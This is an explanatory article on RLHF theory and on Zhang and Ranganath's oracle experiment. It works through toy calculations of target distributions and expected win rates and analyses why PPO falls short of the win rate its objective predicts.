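# Why RLHF can fall short of the win rate its objective predicts, even with a perfect preference classifier

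## RLHF, preference data and win rate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on comparisons. People, or a model that stands in for them, pick the better of two responses to a prompt, and training makes responses of the favoured kind more likely. The objective that RLHF maximises has an exact mathematical solution, which gives the rate at which the trained model's responses should beat those of the original model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, calculated this rate for a small language model and found that the trained model fell well short of it. The trained model did no better when they replaced the reward model, a learned and therefore imperfect approximation of the preferences, with the classifier that judged the final results.

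### From comparisons to a score

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer sequence called post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model.

The first step, supervised fine-tuning, is necessary because a pretrained model only continues text. It may well follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches it to respond to the question. Before preference training, developers save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model. Preference training then limits how far the model moves from this copy, and win rate is often measured against the copy's responses.

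The preference data consist of prompts, a pair of responses to each prompt, and a label that records which response won. The developer chooses the prompts and the models that write the responses (often one model, sampled twice), but the labels come from the judges. Since judges disagree, their preferences are naturally described as probabilities. A preference classifier is a function that takes a prompt x and two responses, y₀ and y₁, and returns the probability that a judge prefers y₁.

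Comparisons are awkward to train on directly, so standard RLHF turns them into scores. A reward model takes one prompt and one response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry assumption:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores.

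Bradley-Terry is a strong assumption. A toy case in Zhang and Ranganath's appendix has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The judge prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, these two rates determine the third. The odds multiply, 9 to 1 times 1.5 to 1, so the judge must prefer A to C about 93% of the time. A real judge might prefer A to C only 70% of the time, or even prefer C, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores could then reproduce all three rates.

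To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the labelled pairs, a loss that shrinks as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that scores can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to one set of responses stays accurate on the new responses the language model writes as training changes it.

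### Training against the score

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference model)

The first term averages r(x, y) over prompts and over the model's own responses. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute this divergence, we take the ratio of each response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio over the trained model's responses. It is zero when the two models are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β allows larger moves. The penalty is needed because the reward is only an estimate, and a model trained without the penalty can overfit to the estimate's errors.

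The toy case shows how RLHF trades reward against KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 50% and 40%. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the judge are 2.60 for A, 0.41 for B and 0 for C, so the reference model's average reward is 0.46. A model that writes them with probabilities 60%, 7% and 33% averages 1.59, a gain of 1.13, at a KL divergence of 0.87. The RLHF objective favors this model over the reference when β = 1, but not when β = 2, because the KL penalty doubles and exceeds the gain.

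A real language model can write far too many responses to list like this, so training works from samples. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Zhang and Ranganath also use it in their experiment. One update goes roughly as follows.

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of prompts.
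2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts the KL charge token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).
3. A further network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the amount by which the outcome beat that prediction. This baseline matters because a score of 2 means little by itself: it is good news on a prompt where the model usually gets 1 and bad news where it usually gets 3.
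4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, within a limit.

The limit in the last step distinguishes PPO. For each token, the algorithm tracks the ratio between its new probability and its probability when the model sampled it. Raising that ratio above 1 + ε does not improve the objective when the advantage is positive, and neither does lowering it below 1 − ε when the advantage is negative. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2. With that value, if a token had a probability of 10% when sampled, the incentive to raise it stops at 12% if the token turned out well, and the incentive to lower it stops at 8% if it turned out badly. According to Lambert, it is common to take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling a new one.

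The clipping matters because several steps on the same stale samples can ruin a model. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. These were small networks controlling simulated bodies, but the danger also applies to language models.

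The clip and the KL penalty both limit how much the model changes, but they measure that change from different starting points. The clip limits how far one update moves the model from the version that wrote the current batch, so the model can still move far over many updates. The KL penalty increases with the model's total distance from the reference model. The objective includes the KL penalty but not the clip, so only the penalty enters the calculation of where training should end up.

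### Win rate

The usual way to grade the result is the win rate: the probability that a judge prefers the model's response to one from a stated opponent. Written out, it is an average over three things, the prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses:

win rate = average over x, y and y₀ of P(y preferred to y₀ | x)

In practice, evaluators sample some prompts, have both models respond, and ask the judge which response is better. A typical example is *MixDPO* (2026), a preference-learning paper that uses 425 test examples per dataset and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It compares the trained model with the supervised fine-tuned model to isolate what preference training added. Against this baseline, a 50% win rate means no improvement, because a model wins half the time against a copy of itself.

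In the toy case, A beats a random response from the reference model 87% of the time, B 50% and C 41%. The model that writes A, B and C with probabilities 60%, 7% and 33% therefore has a win rate of 69%. A different model, with probabilities 56%, 43% and 1%, has a win rate of just over 70% because it almost never writes C, the worst response, although it writes A slightly less often.

The definition requires only the pairwise preference probabilities for the responses being compared, not scores or a Bradley-Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses the same average and makes this point explicitly.

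Zhang and Ranganath go further and argue, based on two conditions, that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data alone can support.

**Preference-consistency** concerns the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each give one fixed response. In this case, the evaluation must be an increasing function of the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. An evaluation that breaks this condition can give a high score to a model that always writes the response people like less.

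**Prevalence-consistency** requires an evaluation to weight responses, prompts and opponents by how often they occur. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the other 70%, its score must be 30% of model 1's score plus 70% of model 2's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts or opponents. An evaluation that violates this requirement weights responses by a distribution other than the model's own, or weights prompts or opponents by a distribution other than the chosen one.

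The proof starts from the fact that any model is a mixture of models that always give one response. The prompt distribution and the opponent are mixtures in the same way. Prevalence-consistency makes the evaluation of a mixture a weighted sum over single triples of prompt, response and opposing response. Preference-consistency makes the value of each triple h(P), where P is the preference probability and h is some increasing function. The evaluation is therefore an average of h(P), which is a win rate with h applied to P.

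This excludes some popular measures, such as how accurately a model or its reward ranks the pairs of responses in a stored dataset. The model may hardly ever write those responses, and Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which this accuracy correlated little with win rate.

The theorem's conclusion depends on accepting its second condition, proportional weighting. This condition excludes by definition any measure of a model's worst responses or of the variety of its responses, and someone deploying a model might reasonably care about both. The theorem also doesn't specify which opponent or which h to use. These reservations matter little for whether RLHF delivers what its objective implies, because the objective is itself a win rate.

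### Why maximising reward is a form of win rate optimisation

The transform h determines which improvements in the preference probability count most. Three choices matter for the experiment: the identity, which leaves the probability unchanged and gives the ordinary win rate; the logarithm; and the logit, log(P / (1 − P)), which is the log odds. The table shows how much weight each gives to three improvements.

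| Change in P | Identity | Log | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 0.09 | 2.30 | 2.40 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.40 |

RLHF corresponds to the logit, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function σ, so under Bradley-Terry

logit P(y preferred to y₀ | x) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀)

Averaging over the opponent's responses leaves the first term unchanged, because it does not involve the opponent. The second term becomes the opponent's average reward on that prompt, which does not depend on the trained model. Maximising the average reward is therefore the same as maximising the average logit of the preference probability. Azar and colleagues prove this equivalence and show that it still holds with the KL penalty, because the penalty is the same in both objectives.

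RLHF is therefore win rate optimisation with a particular transform h, plus a penalty for distance from the reference model. If there were no penalty and Bradley-Terry held, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, whatever the choice of h or the opposing model. The penalty makes different transforms lead to different target distributions (the exact maximisers of the objective), each with its own win rate.

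Azar and colleagues are concerned that the logit gives a large reward for making a near-certain win slightly more certain, as the last row of the table suggests. If the judge always prefers one response to another, the gap between their scores has to be infinite, and the target distribution gives the other response zero probability however large β is. In practice, a fitted reward model produces finite scores, and they think this underfitting helps keep ordinary RLHF close to the reference model.

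### Two methods without reinforcement learning

Zhang and Ranganath's experiment compares RLHF with two simpler methods. One is supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, which trains the model to reproduce the winner of each labelled pair, without a reward model or fresh sampling. In the ideal case, this multiplies each response's original probability by that response's average chance of winning, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the toy case, A's probability would rise only from 10% to about 17%.

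Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also dispenses with the separate reward model. It scores each response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and fits these scores to the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. When Bradley-Terry holds, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, but before training reaches that optimum, a lower loss doesn't necessarily make a better model. Of the two toy models above, the one with the 69% win rate has the lower DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64), and it has also moved slightly further from the reference model.

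## How the expected win rate is derived

For a given reward and β, exactly one distribution over responses, the target distribution, maximises the RLHF objective. The expected win rate is how often its responses beat those of the reference model. The target distribution and the expected win rate both have exact formulas, and the toy case is small enough to work through by hand. As before, the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 50% and 40%, and the judge prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time.

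### The target distribution

Consider a single prompt, and assume that training can give the responses any probabilities at all. Let π(y) be the probability of response y under the model in training and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model. The objective for this prompt, with the KL divergence in full, is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where Σ adds over all possible responses. Four steps lead to the maximiser.

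1. Take −β outside both sums: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] − r(y)/β }.
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), move it inside the other logarithm: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ].
3. The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) are positive but don't usually sum to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution: π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
4. Replace the denominator in step 2 with Z π*(y): J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

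Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the RLHF objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the target distribution.

In the toy case with β = 1, the exponentials of the scores 2.60, 0.41 and 0 are 13.5, 1.5 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.35, 0.75 and 0.40, which sum to Z = 2.5. Dividing by Z gives the target distribution of 54% A, 30% B and 16% C. Its value on the objective is log 2.5, or 0.92, while the reference model's is 0.46. The earlier toy model with probabilities 60%, 7% and 33% gets 0.72. Its shortfall of 0.20 from the maximum equals its KL divergence to the target, as follows from step 4.

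This divergence measures distance from the target, whereas the one in the penalty measures distance from the reference model. Statisticians call it the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the responses of the model being trained rather than those of the target. This is convenient because a program can sample from the model but has no direct way to sample from the target. However, a response the model never writes adds nothing to the average. Suppose a model never writes A and splits its probability between B and C in the target's proportions. Its reverse KL divergence is only 0.78, although the target writes A more than half the time. The forward divergence, which averages over the target's responses, is infinite for this model.

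The result is older than current RLHF practice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already describes training a language model with PPO on reward minus a KL penalty. In that paper, β can be constant or can vary during training to hold the KL divergence at a chosen value. The derivation above needs a constant β because changing β changes the target.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the target distribution is the posterior. They argue that even a perfect reward needs the penalty, because nobody wants a model that writes only its single best response. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates their proof with β explicit and notes that the same argument underlies variational inference,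 a standard way to approximate posteriors.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also start from this formula, which they credit to earlier work, and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in Bradley-Terry comparisons and leaves the probability-ratio score that DPO uses. Rafailov and colleagues also show that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not change the target distribution.

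The formula also shows how much the reference model matters. For any two responses,

log odds under the target = log odds under the reference + (difference in reward) / β

The reference model writes B five times as often as A. At β = 2 the reward shifts the odds of A against B from 1:5 to only 3:5, so the target still writes B more often, although the judge prefers A nine times in ten. A becomes more likely than B only when β is below about 1.37. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the correct trade-off for RLHF but argue that DPO then pursues a different objective. Their conclusion about DPO looks too strong, because the two methods have the same optimum whichever response the target makes more likely, provided that Bradley-Terry holds and the labels reflect the judge's actual probabilities.

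### From the target to a win rate

Let w(x, y) be the average chance that response y beats a response from the reference model. For A, this is half of 10% (when the reference model also writes A), plus 90% of 50%, plus 93.1% of 40%, or 87.2% in all. The same sum gives 50.0% for B and 40.7% for C. The expected win rate is the average of these chances under the target distribution. At β = 1 it is

0.54 × 87.2% + 0.30 × 50.0% + 0.16 × 40.7% = 68.6%

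An appendix by Zhang and Ranganath gives the general formula, which covers any transform h:

expected win rate = average over x of [ Σ π_ref(y | x) g(x, y) w(x, y) / Σ π_ref(y | x) g(x, y) ]

g(x, y) = exp( (1/β) × average over y₀ of h(P(y preferred to y₀ | x)) )

Here y₀ is a response from the reference model. The numerator weights each response's chance of winning by g. Like Z, the denominator normalizes the weights so that they sum to 1. For RLHF, where h is the logit, g equals exp(r(x, y)/β) under Bradley-Terry, up to a factor that cancels.

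Every average in this formula is over responses sampled from the reference model, so one can estimate the expected win rate before training. The estimate becomes less reliable when β is small and a few rare responses get most of the weight in the average.

The general form doesn't require Bradley-Terry preferences. Suppose the judge's preferences form a cycle, where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No set of scores reproduces these preferences, but the average logits still exist (0.94 for A, −0.06 for B and −0.16 for C). At β = 1 they give a target of 24% A, 44% B and 32% C, with an expected win rate of about 53%. This matters because an oracle classifies pairs, and its preferences need not match any scoring of single responses.

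For the original judge, the prediction changes with β as follows.

| β | A | B | C | KL from reference | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.6% | 44.4% | 29.0% | 0.11 | 57.2% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% | 0.61 | 68.6% |
| 0.5 | 92.3% | 5.7% | 2.0% | 1.87 | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 2.30 | 87.2% |

Under Bradley-Terry, the expected win rate never falls as β decreases, because a smaller β moves probability towards responses with higher scores, which are more likely to be preferred over any given alternative. So if a trained model's win rate drops when β decreases, the target distribution for the true scores can't be the reason.

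The expected win rate approaches 87.2% as β approaches zero. No model can do better, because even one that always writes A sometimes loses. Of the remaining 12.8 points, 5 are lost when the reference model also writes A, since each side then wins half the time. The other 7.8 are lost because the judge sometimes prefers B or C. A judge who always chose A over the other two would raise the ceiling to 95%. Two long responses from real language models are rarely identical, so the ceiling there depends mostly on how often the judge is unsure and how often the reference model already writes something as good.

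The predicted win rate also depends on the transform. In the toy case at β = 1, it is 52.0% for the identity, 54.0% for the log and 68.6% for the logit. The identity averages probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so the averages for A (0.87) and C (0.41) differ by less than 0.5. After exponentiation, A's weight is only 1.6 times C's under the identity, compared with 13.5 times under the logit. At β = 0.1, the predictions are 81.8% for the identity, 86.9% for the log and 87.2% for the logit. Transforms compared at equal β are therefore not compared at equal distance from the reference model, because the same β permits much larger moves under the logit than under the identity.

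When Bradley-Terry holds, DPO has the same expected win rate as RLHF at the same β. For supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses, w(x, y) replaces g(x, y). Zhang and Ranganath show that its expected win rate simplifies to 50% plus twice the variance of w among the reference model's responses, averaged over prompts. In the toy case, the variance is 0.017 and the expected win rate is 53.5%. If the reference model's responses were all equally good, the variance would be zero, and both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF at any β would have an expected win rate of 50%, because reweighting equally good responses doesn't improve the average.

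### Splitting the shortfall

So far the reward has matched the judge. In ordinary RLHF, the model trains on a learned reward that differs from the oracle's, so its target distribution differs too. If we subtract the win rate of this second target and add it back, the shortfall splits into two parts:

- **Reward mismatch** is the win rate of the oracle's target minus the win rate of the learned reward's target.
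- **Optimisation error** is the win rate of the learned reward's target minus the win rate of the trained model.

The oracle judges every win rate here, including that of the learned reward's target.

Suppose the learned reward model scores A at 1.5 instead of 2.60 and scores B and C correctly. It still ranks the responses in the right order but underrates the best one. Suppose also that training at β = 1 ends at 20% A, 45% B and 35% C.

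| Distribution | A | B | C | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's target | 54.0% | 30.0% | 16.0% | 68.6% |
| Learned reward's target | 28.0% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 58.1% |
| Trained model | 20.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 54.2% |

Reward mismatch makes up 10.5 points of the 14.4-point shortfall, and optimisation error makes up the other 3.9. A reward model can therefore account for most of a shortfall even when it orders every pair correctly, because the target depends on how far apart the scores are.

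Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction, without numbers, between a target that fails to capture what people want and training that fails to approximate the target. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) give a finer division in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They assume that the true reward is available, which rules out reward mismatch, and they bound the shortfall in the objective's value, not in win rate, by three terms. One is the failure to reach an optimum on the training prompts. The other two arise because those prompts are a finite sample. The best achievable value on them differs from the best value overall, and the trained model performs differently on prompts it hasn't seen.

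Optimisation error in win rate includes any failure to generalise from the training prompts when evaluators use new ones. It also includes the network's limits. The derivation let π take any values, but Korbak and colleagues note that a language model's parameters may not be able to represent the target.

If the oracle supplies the reward, with the same transform and β as in the prediction, the mismatch disappears because the two targets are identical and have the same win rate. Any remaining shortfall is optimisation error, provided that the expected win rate is correct. This is why Zhang and Ranganath train with the oracle. In the toy case, switching to the oracle reward would raise the trained model's win rate from 54.2% to 64.7% if optimisation error stayed at 3.9 points. If the win rate stayed at 54.2%, the whole 14.4-point shortfall would be optimisation error.

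If a shortfall remains after the oracle replaces the learned reward in training, the learned reward may still have contributed to the shortfall in the original run. The swap changes the target, so optimisation error may differ between the two runs. The learned reward's target has a KL divergence of 0.14 from the reference model, while the oracle's target has one of 0.61, so training with the oracle has to move the policy further. A shortfall with the oracle shows that one can arise without reward mismatch. Measuring how much the mismatch contributed to the original shortfall requires calculating the win rate of the learned reward's target, with the learned reward in the weights and the oracle as the judge.

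Optimisation error can also be negative. Suppose a reward model swaps the scores of A and C. Its target writes C 86% of the time and wins only 43% of comparisons. A model that training left unchanged would still win 50%, so its optimisation error is about −7 points, while the reward mismatch is about 26. Better optimisation would make this model worse. A small total shortfall can therefore result from a bad reward and weak training that partly offset each other.

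A correct reward doesn't rule out a negative value either, because the target maximises reward minus the penalty, not the win rate. At β = 1, a model that always writes A wins 87.2% of the time, 18.6 points above the expected win rate. But its value on the objective is 0.30, lower than the reference model's 0.46, because it has moved much too far for that β. Its win rate would make training look successful, and only its KL divergence from the reference model, 2.30 compared with the target's 0.61, would show that training had missed the target.

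## The experiment that replaced the reward model with an oracle

Zhang and Ranganath designed their experiment so that they would know the true preferences exactly. They fine-tuned a language model to act as a judge, or oracle, and replaced the human labels with its own. They then used several methods to train models on the new labels, and had the same oracle score the results. In one set of runs, the oracle also supplied the reward.

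### The oracle and its labels

All the models start from Pythia-2.8b, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The preference data come from two public datasets. In OpenAssistant, volunteers wrote and ranked several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH) contains pairs of chatbot responses and records which one a human chose. Zhang and Ranganath kept only the English examples from OpenAssistant, and only the first turn of each conversation. They then split every ranking into all possible pairs, so three ranked answers produce three pairs.

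Zhang and Ranganath trained one oracle per dataset by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8b on the human-labelled pairs. The prompt contains the instruction and two responses, A and B, and stops just before the letter of the better one. The model's probabilities for the two letters give its preference. Judges of this kind often favour a response because of its position, so every pair appears in the training data in both orders. To judge a new pair, they run the oracle on both orders and average the results.

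The oracle's choice matches the human label 68.8% of the time on the evaluation data, where guessing would give 50%. Zhang and Ranganath report only this one figure for the two oracles. Raising the maximum input length from 512 to 1,024 tokens did not improve the match rate. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the human labels, since people often disagree about which response is better.

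To simulate a judge with stronger opinions than the model behind the oracle, Zhang and Ranganath divide the model's log odds by a temperature of 0.2, which raises the odds to the fifth power. A preference of 55% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 88%, and 70% becomes almost 99%. The favourite in each pair stays the same.

Sharpening the oracle also raises the win rate that RLHF should reach. RLHF's reward is on the scale of log odds, so multiplying all the log odds by five has the same effect on the target distribution as dividing β by five. In the toy case with three responses, this raises the expected win rate at β = 1 from 68.6% to about 95%, because the target distribution then puts almost all its probability on A, and the judge almost never prefers B or C to A. The largest β in the experiment is 1, which is equivalent to 0.2 with the unsharpened oracle, so even the strongest KL penalty is fairly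 weak.

The oracle is "perfect" only because the experiment defines its preferences as the truth. It is a mediocre model of people and, after sharpening, probably an overconfident one. These flaws don't matter for explaining why the win rate falls short, and treating the oracle as the truth even rules out one possible cause. A common worry about learned reward models is that training finds odd responses they overrate. Here the oracle both supplies the reward and judges the result, so such responses count as real wins and would raise the observed win rate. For the same reason, a high win rate in this experiment wouldn't show that people like the responses.

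### Rewards, training and evaluation

Zhang and Ranganath compare rewards from an ordinary reward model, a learned judge, and the oracle itself. They trained the reward model on the oracle's labels under the Bradley-Terry assumption, and it predicts the oracle's choice for 82.8% of pairs on OpenAssistant and 81.4% on HH. The judge takes both responses as input, as the oracle does, and makes no Bradley-Terry assumption. It predicts the oracle's choice for 80.5% of pairs on OpenAssistant and 85.2% on HH.

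The Bradley-Terry assumption therefore helps a little on OpenAssistant and hurts on HH. Zhang and Ranganath expected this because OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked all the answers to a prompt, which fits a single score per answer, while HH has no such ranking. But both learned models were trained on the oracle's labels, and the oracle need not rank responses consistently. Their explanation therefore holds only to the extent that the oracle learned the ranking from its own training data.

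These accuracies understate the quality of the learned models if the labels are random draws from the oracle's probabilities, because then even the oracle couldn't predict every label. Zhang and Ranganath don't specify whether they are.

The reference model is Pythia-2.8b fine-tuned on all the responses in a dataset, both preferred and rejected. This brings the model close to the distribution that produced the labelled pairs. The formula for the expected win rate of supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses assumes this, but the formula for RLHF doesn't need it because RLHF samples new responses from the model.

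For the reinforcement learning runs, Zhang and Ranganath used PPO from TRL, a widely used open-source library. They set the batch size to 128 and the learning rate to 10⁻⁶, the highest of three values they tried on OpenAssistant. They left every other setting at its default. They saved the model every five steps and kept the version with the best policy loss, which is PPO's training loss without the value-function term. They did not use the win rate to choose a version.

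The experiment ran PPO with all 72 combinations of three reward sources, three transforms h (identity, log and logit), four values of β (1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and two datasets. RLHF corresponds to the reward model with the logit transform.

For RLHF, the reward is the reward model's score for the response. In all the other runs, the program draws one response from the reference model as an opponent and applies the transform to the probability that the new response is preferred to it. Averaging over many opponents would give the right objective, but using one random opponent makes the reward noisy. Switching from RLHF to the oracle with the logit therefore makes the reward both correct and noisier. The learned judge has the same noise as the oracle, so it is useful as a second comparison.

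To measure win rates, Zhang and Ranganath had the oracle compare the trained model's responses with the reference model's on 100 prompts from each dataset's test set, using the same prompts for every model.

### Expected and observed win rates

Zhang and Ranganath plot the expected and observed win rates of three methods on OpenAssistant. Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses performs about as well as expected. DPO does too when β is large, but it falls short when β is small. RLHF falls well short of its expected win rate. The expected values are plotted without printed numbers, so the exact size of the shortfall is unknown. They include no such plot for HH, so the evidence for a shortfall against a calculated prediction comes from a single dataset.

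Supervised fine-tuning has an easier task than the other two methods. If a judge is completely decisive and consistent, and the reference model never writes two equally good responses, the responses' chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their variance is then 1/12, and the expected win rate for supervised fine-tuning is only 66.7%. Best-of-2, which draws two responses and keeps the better one, has the same win rate, because the best of three random responses is in the pair two times out of three. RLHF with a small β has a far higher expected win rate.

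The comparison with DPO is more informative, because under Bradley-Terry DPO and RLHF have the same expected win rate at the same β. DPO roughly reached that win rate at large β and RLHF did not, so the difference must come from how the two methods try to reach it. RLHF's separate reward model, which adds its own errors, and its use of PPO could each contribute.

The observed win rate of RLHF also rises from 58.5% at β = 1 to 66.7% at β = 0.1, then unexpectedly falls to 64.0% and 62.1% as β shrinks further. Zhang and Ranganath take this rise and fall as a sign that something other than the target distribution affects the result. The expected win rate can't fall as β shrinks when the reward is the true scores, but it can with a learned reward, because a weaker penalty lets the model move further towards responses that the reward model overrates. The rise and fall alone therefore doesn't rule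 out a bad reward, and the drop of less than 5 points is small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

### The results with the oracle as reward

Zhang and Ranganath used the oracle with the logit to test whether the reward model's errors caused the shortfall. The table gives the win rates over the reference model for the three sources of reward, all with the logit. The numbers in brackets are probably standard errors.

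| Dataset | Source of reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Reward model (RLHF) | 58.5 (1.8) | 66.7 (1.2) | 64.0 (3.4) | 62.1 (3.7) |
| OpenAssistant | Learned judge | 48.7 (1.3) | 65.1 (1.2) | 54.2 (3.2) | 62.0 (3.5) |
| OpenAssistant | Oracle | 46.2 (1.6) | 53.7 (2.9) | 44.3 (2.6) | 49.6 (3.1) |
| HH | Reward model (RLHF) | 54.6 (0.7) | 69.4 (0.9) | 63.9 (1.2) | 70.5 (0.9) |
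| HH | Learned judge | 69.2 (0.9) | 48.7 (1.0) | 42.0 (1.5) | 69.2 (0.9) |
| HH | Oracle | 48.6 (0.4) | 50.3 (1.2) | 55.1 (1.1) | 42.0 (1.7) |

PPO did worse with the oracle than with the reward model in all eight comparisons. Averaged over the four values of β, the win rate with the oracle was 48% on OpenAssistant and 49% on HH, so PPO with the correct reward produced no average improvement. With the reward model, the average win rates were 63% and 65%.

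In five of the eight oracle runs, the win rate is below 50%, meaning the oracle preferred the original model's responses more often than those of the model trained on its preferences. One of the five, 49.6% on OpenAssistant, is too close to 50% to count as a decline, but the other four are below 50% by more than twice the number in brackets.

If the oracle's preferences roughly follow Bradley-Terry, the target distribution wins at least 50% of the time at any β, so a win rate below 50% is a shortfall even if we don't know the exact expected win rate. The HH run with β = 0.001 won 42.0%, at least 8 points short of its target, and reward mismatch can't explain any of this gap because the reward was exact. By the same reasoning, the OpenAssistant run with β = 0.01 fell at least 5.7 points short. The real shortfalls are probably much larger, since the expected win rate should be far above 50%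 at such small values of β.

Comparing the oracle with the learned judge is a fairer test of whether a more accurate reward helps, because both rewards have the same form and the same noise from a random opponent. The oracle did worse than the learned judge in six of the eight comparisons and better in two, both on HH. The learned judge averages about 57% on both datasets. This test also gives no sign that a perfect classifier helps.

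The results table omits the KL divergence from the reference model, so it doesn't show whether a model that won about half the time had barely changed or had changed a lot without improving.

### How reliable the numbers are

Zhang and Ranganath don't define the numbers in brackets. The OpenAssistant numbers are consistent with a standard error over 100 prompts, which can't be more than about 5 points. They range from 1.2 to 3.7 in the table above and often exceed 3 at the two smallest values of β. The HH numbers are mostly around 1 point. If each of 100 prompts contributed one comparison, a standard error of 1 point would mean that the oracle's preference varied by only about 10 points between prompts, which is surprisingly little for an oracle that turns a 60% preference into 88%. Averaging several responses per prompt could explain this.

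If the numbers are standard errors, the choice of test prompts can't explain the gap between RLHF and the oracle. On OpenAssistant, the gap is 12 to 20 points, and the combined standard error is 2 to 5 points. The gap is smallest relative to its standard error at β = 0.001, where the gap is 12.5 points and the combined standard error is 4.8.

The larger uncertainty comes from training. Reinforcement learning can produce different models from different random seeds, and a standard error over prompts doesn't capture this variation because it is calculated for a single trained model. Zhang and Ranganath report no repeated runs with different seeds, although they recommend trying multiple seeds to improve results.

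The table gives some idea of how much single runs may vary. With the learned judge on HH, the win rate goes from 69.2% to 48.7% to 42.0% and back to 69.2% as β decreases. The target distribution changes smoothly with β, so it is hard to see why its win rate would fall by 27 points and then recover completely. Random variation in training is a more natural explanation, and it could easily shift any single entry by 10 points or more.

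Another oddity is that three HH runs with the identity transform have the same entry, 69.94 (0.99). Two used the learned judge at different values of β, and the third used the reward model. Three models that write varied responses would be unlikely to agree to the second decimal place, so either training pushed all three towards the same narrow set of responses, or the table contains a copying error.

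The pattern across runs is a safer guide than any single value. If the oracle and the reward model were equally good sources of reward, and each run were an independent coin flip, the oracle would do worse in all eight comparisons only once in 256 times. The runs aren't fully independent, since those on the same dataset share test prompts, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. For the comparison with the learned judge, six or more out of eight would occur by chance about once in seven times. The data therefore support the claim that the oracle brought no visible improvement much better than the claim that a more accurate reward makes training worse, and only the first claim is needed to argue that the reward model isn't the main cause.

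### What Zhang and Ranganath conclude

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well optimisation succeeds matters more in practice than the choice of target distribution. In theory, a perfect classifier and a small β should both improve the target, but across all 72 combinations, neither reliably raised the win rate, and no transform was consistently best. The training loss did correlate with the win rate.

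Zhang and Ranganath also rank the three methods. RLHF's objective has the best theoretical properties, followed by DPO's and then supervised fine-tuning's, but the order is reversed for ease of optimisation. In their summary for general readers, they suggest that improving how these methods train may matter more than choosing the one with the best theoretical properties. Their proposals include alternatives to policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO.

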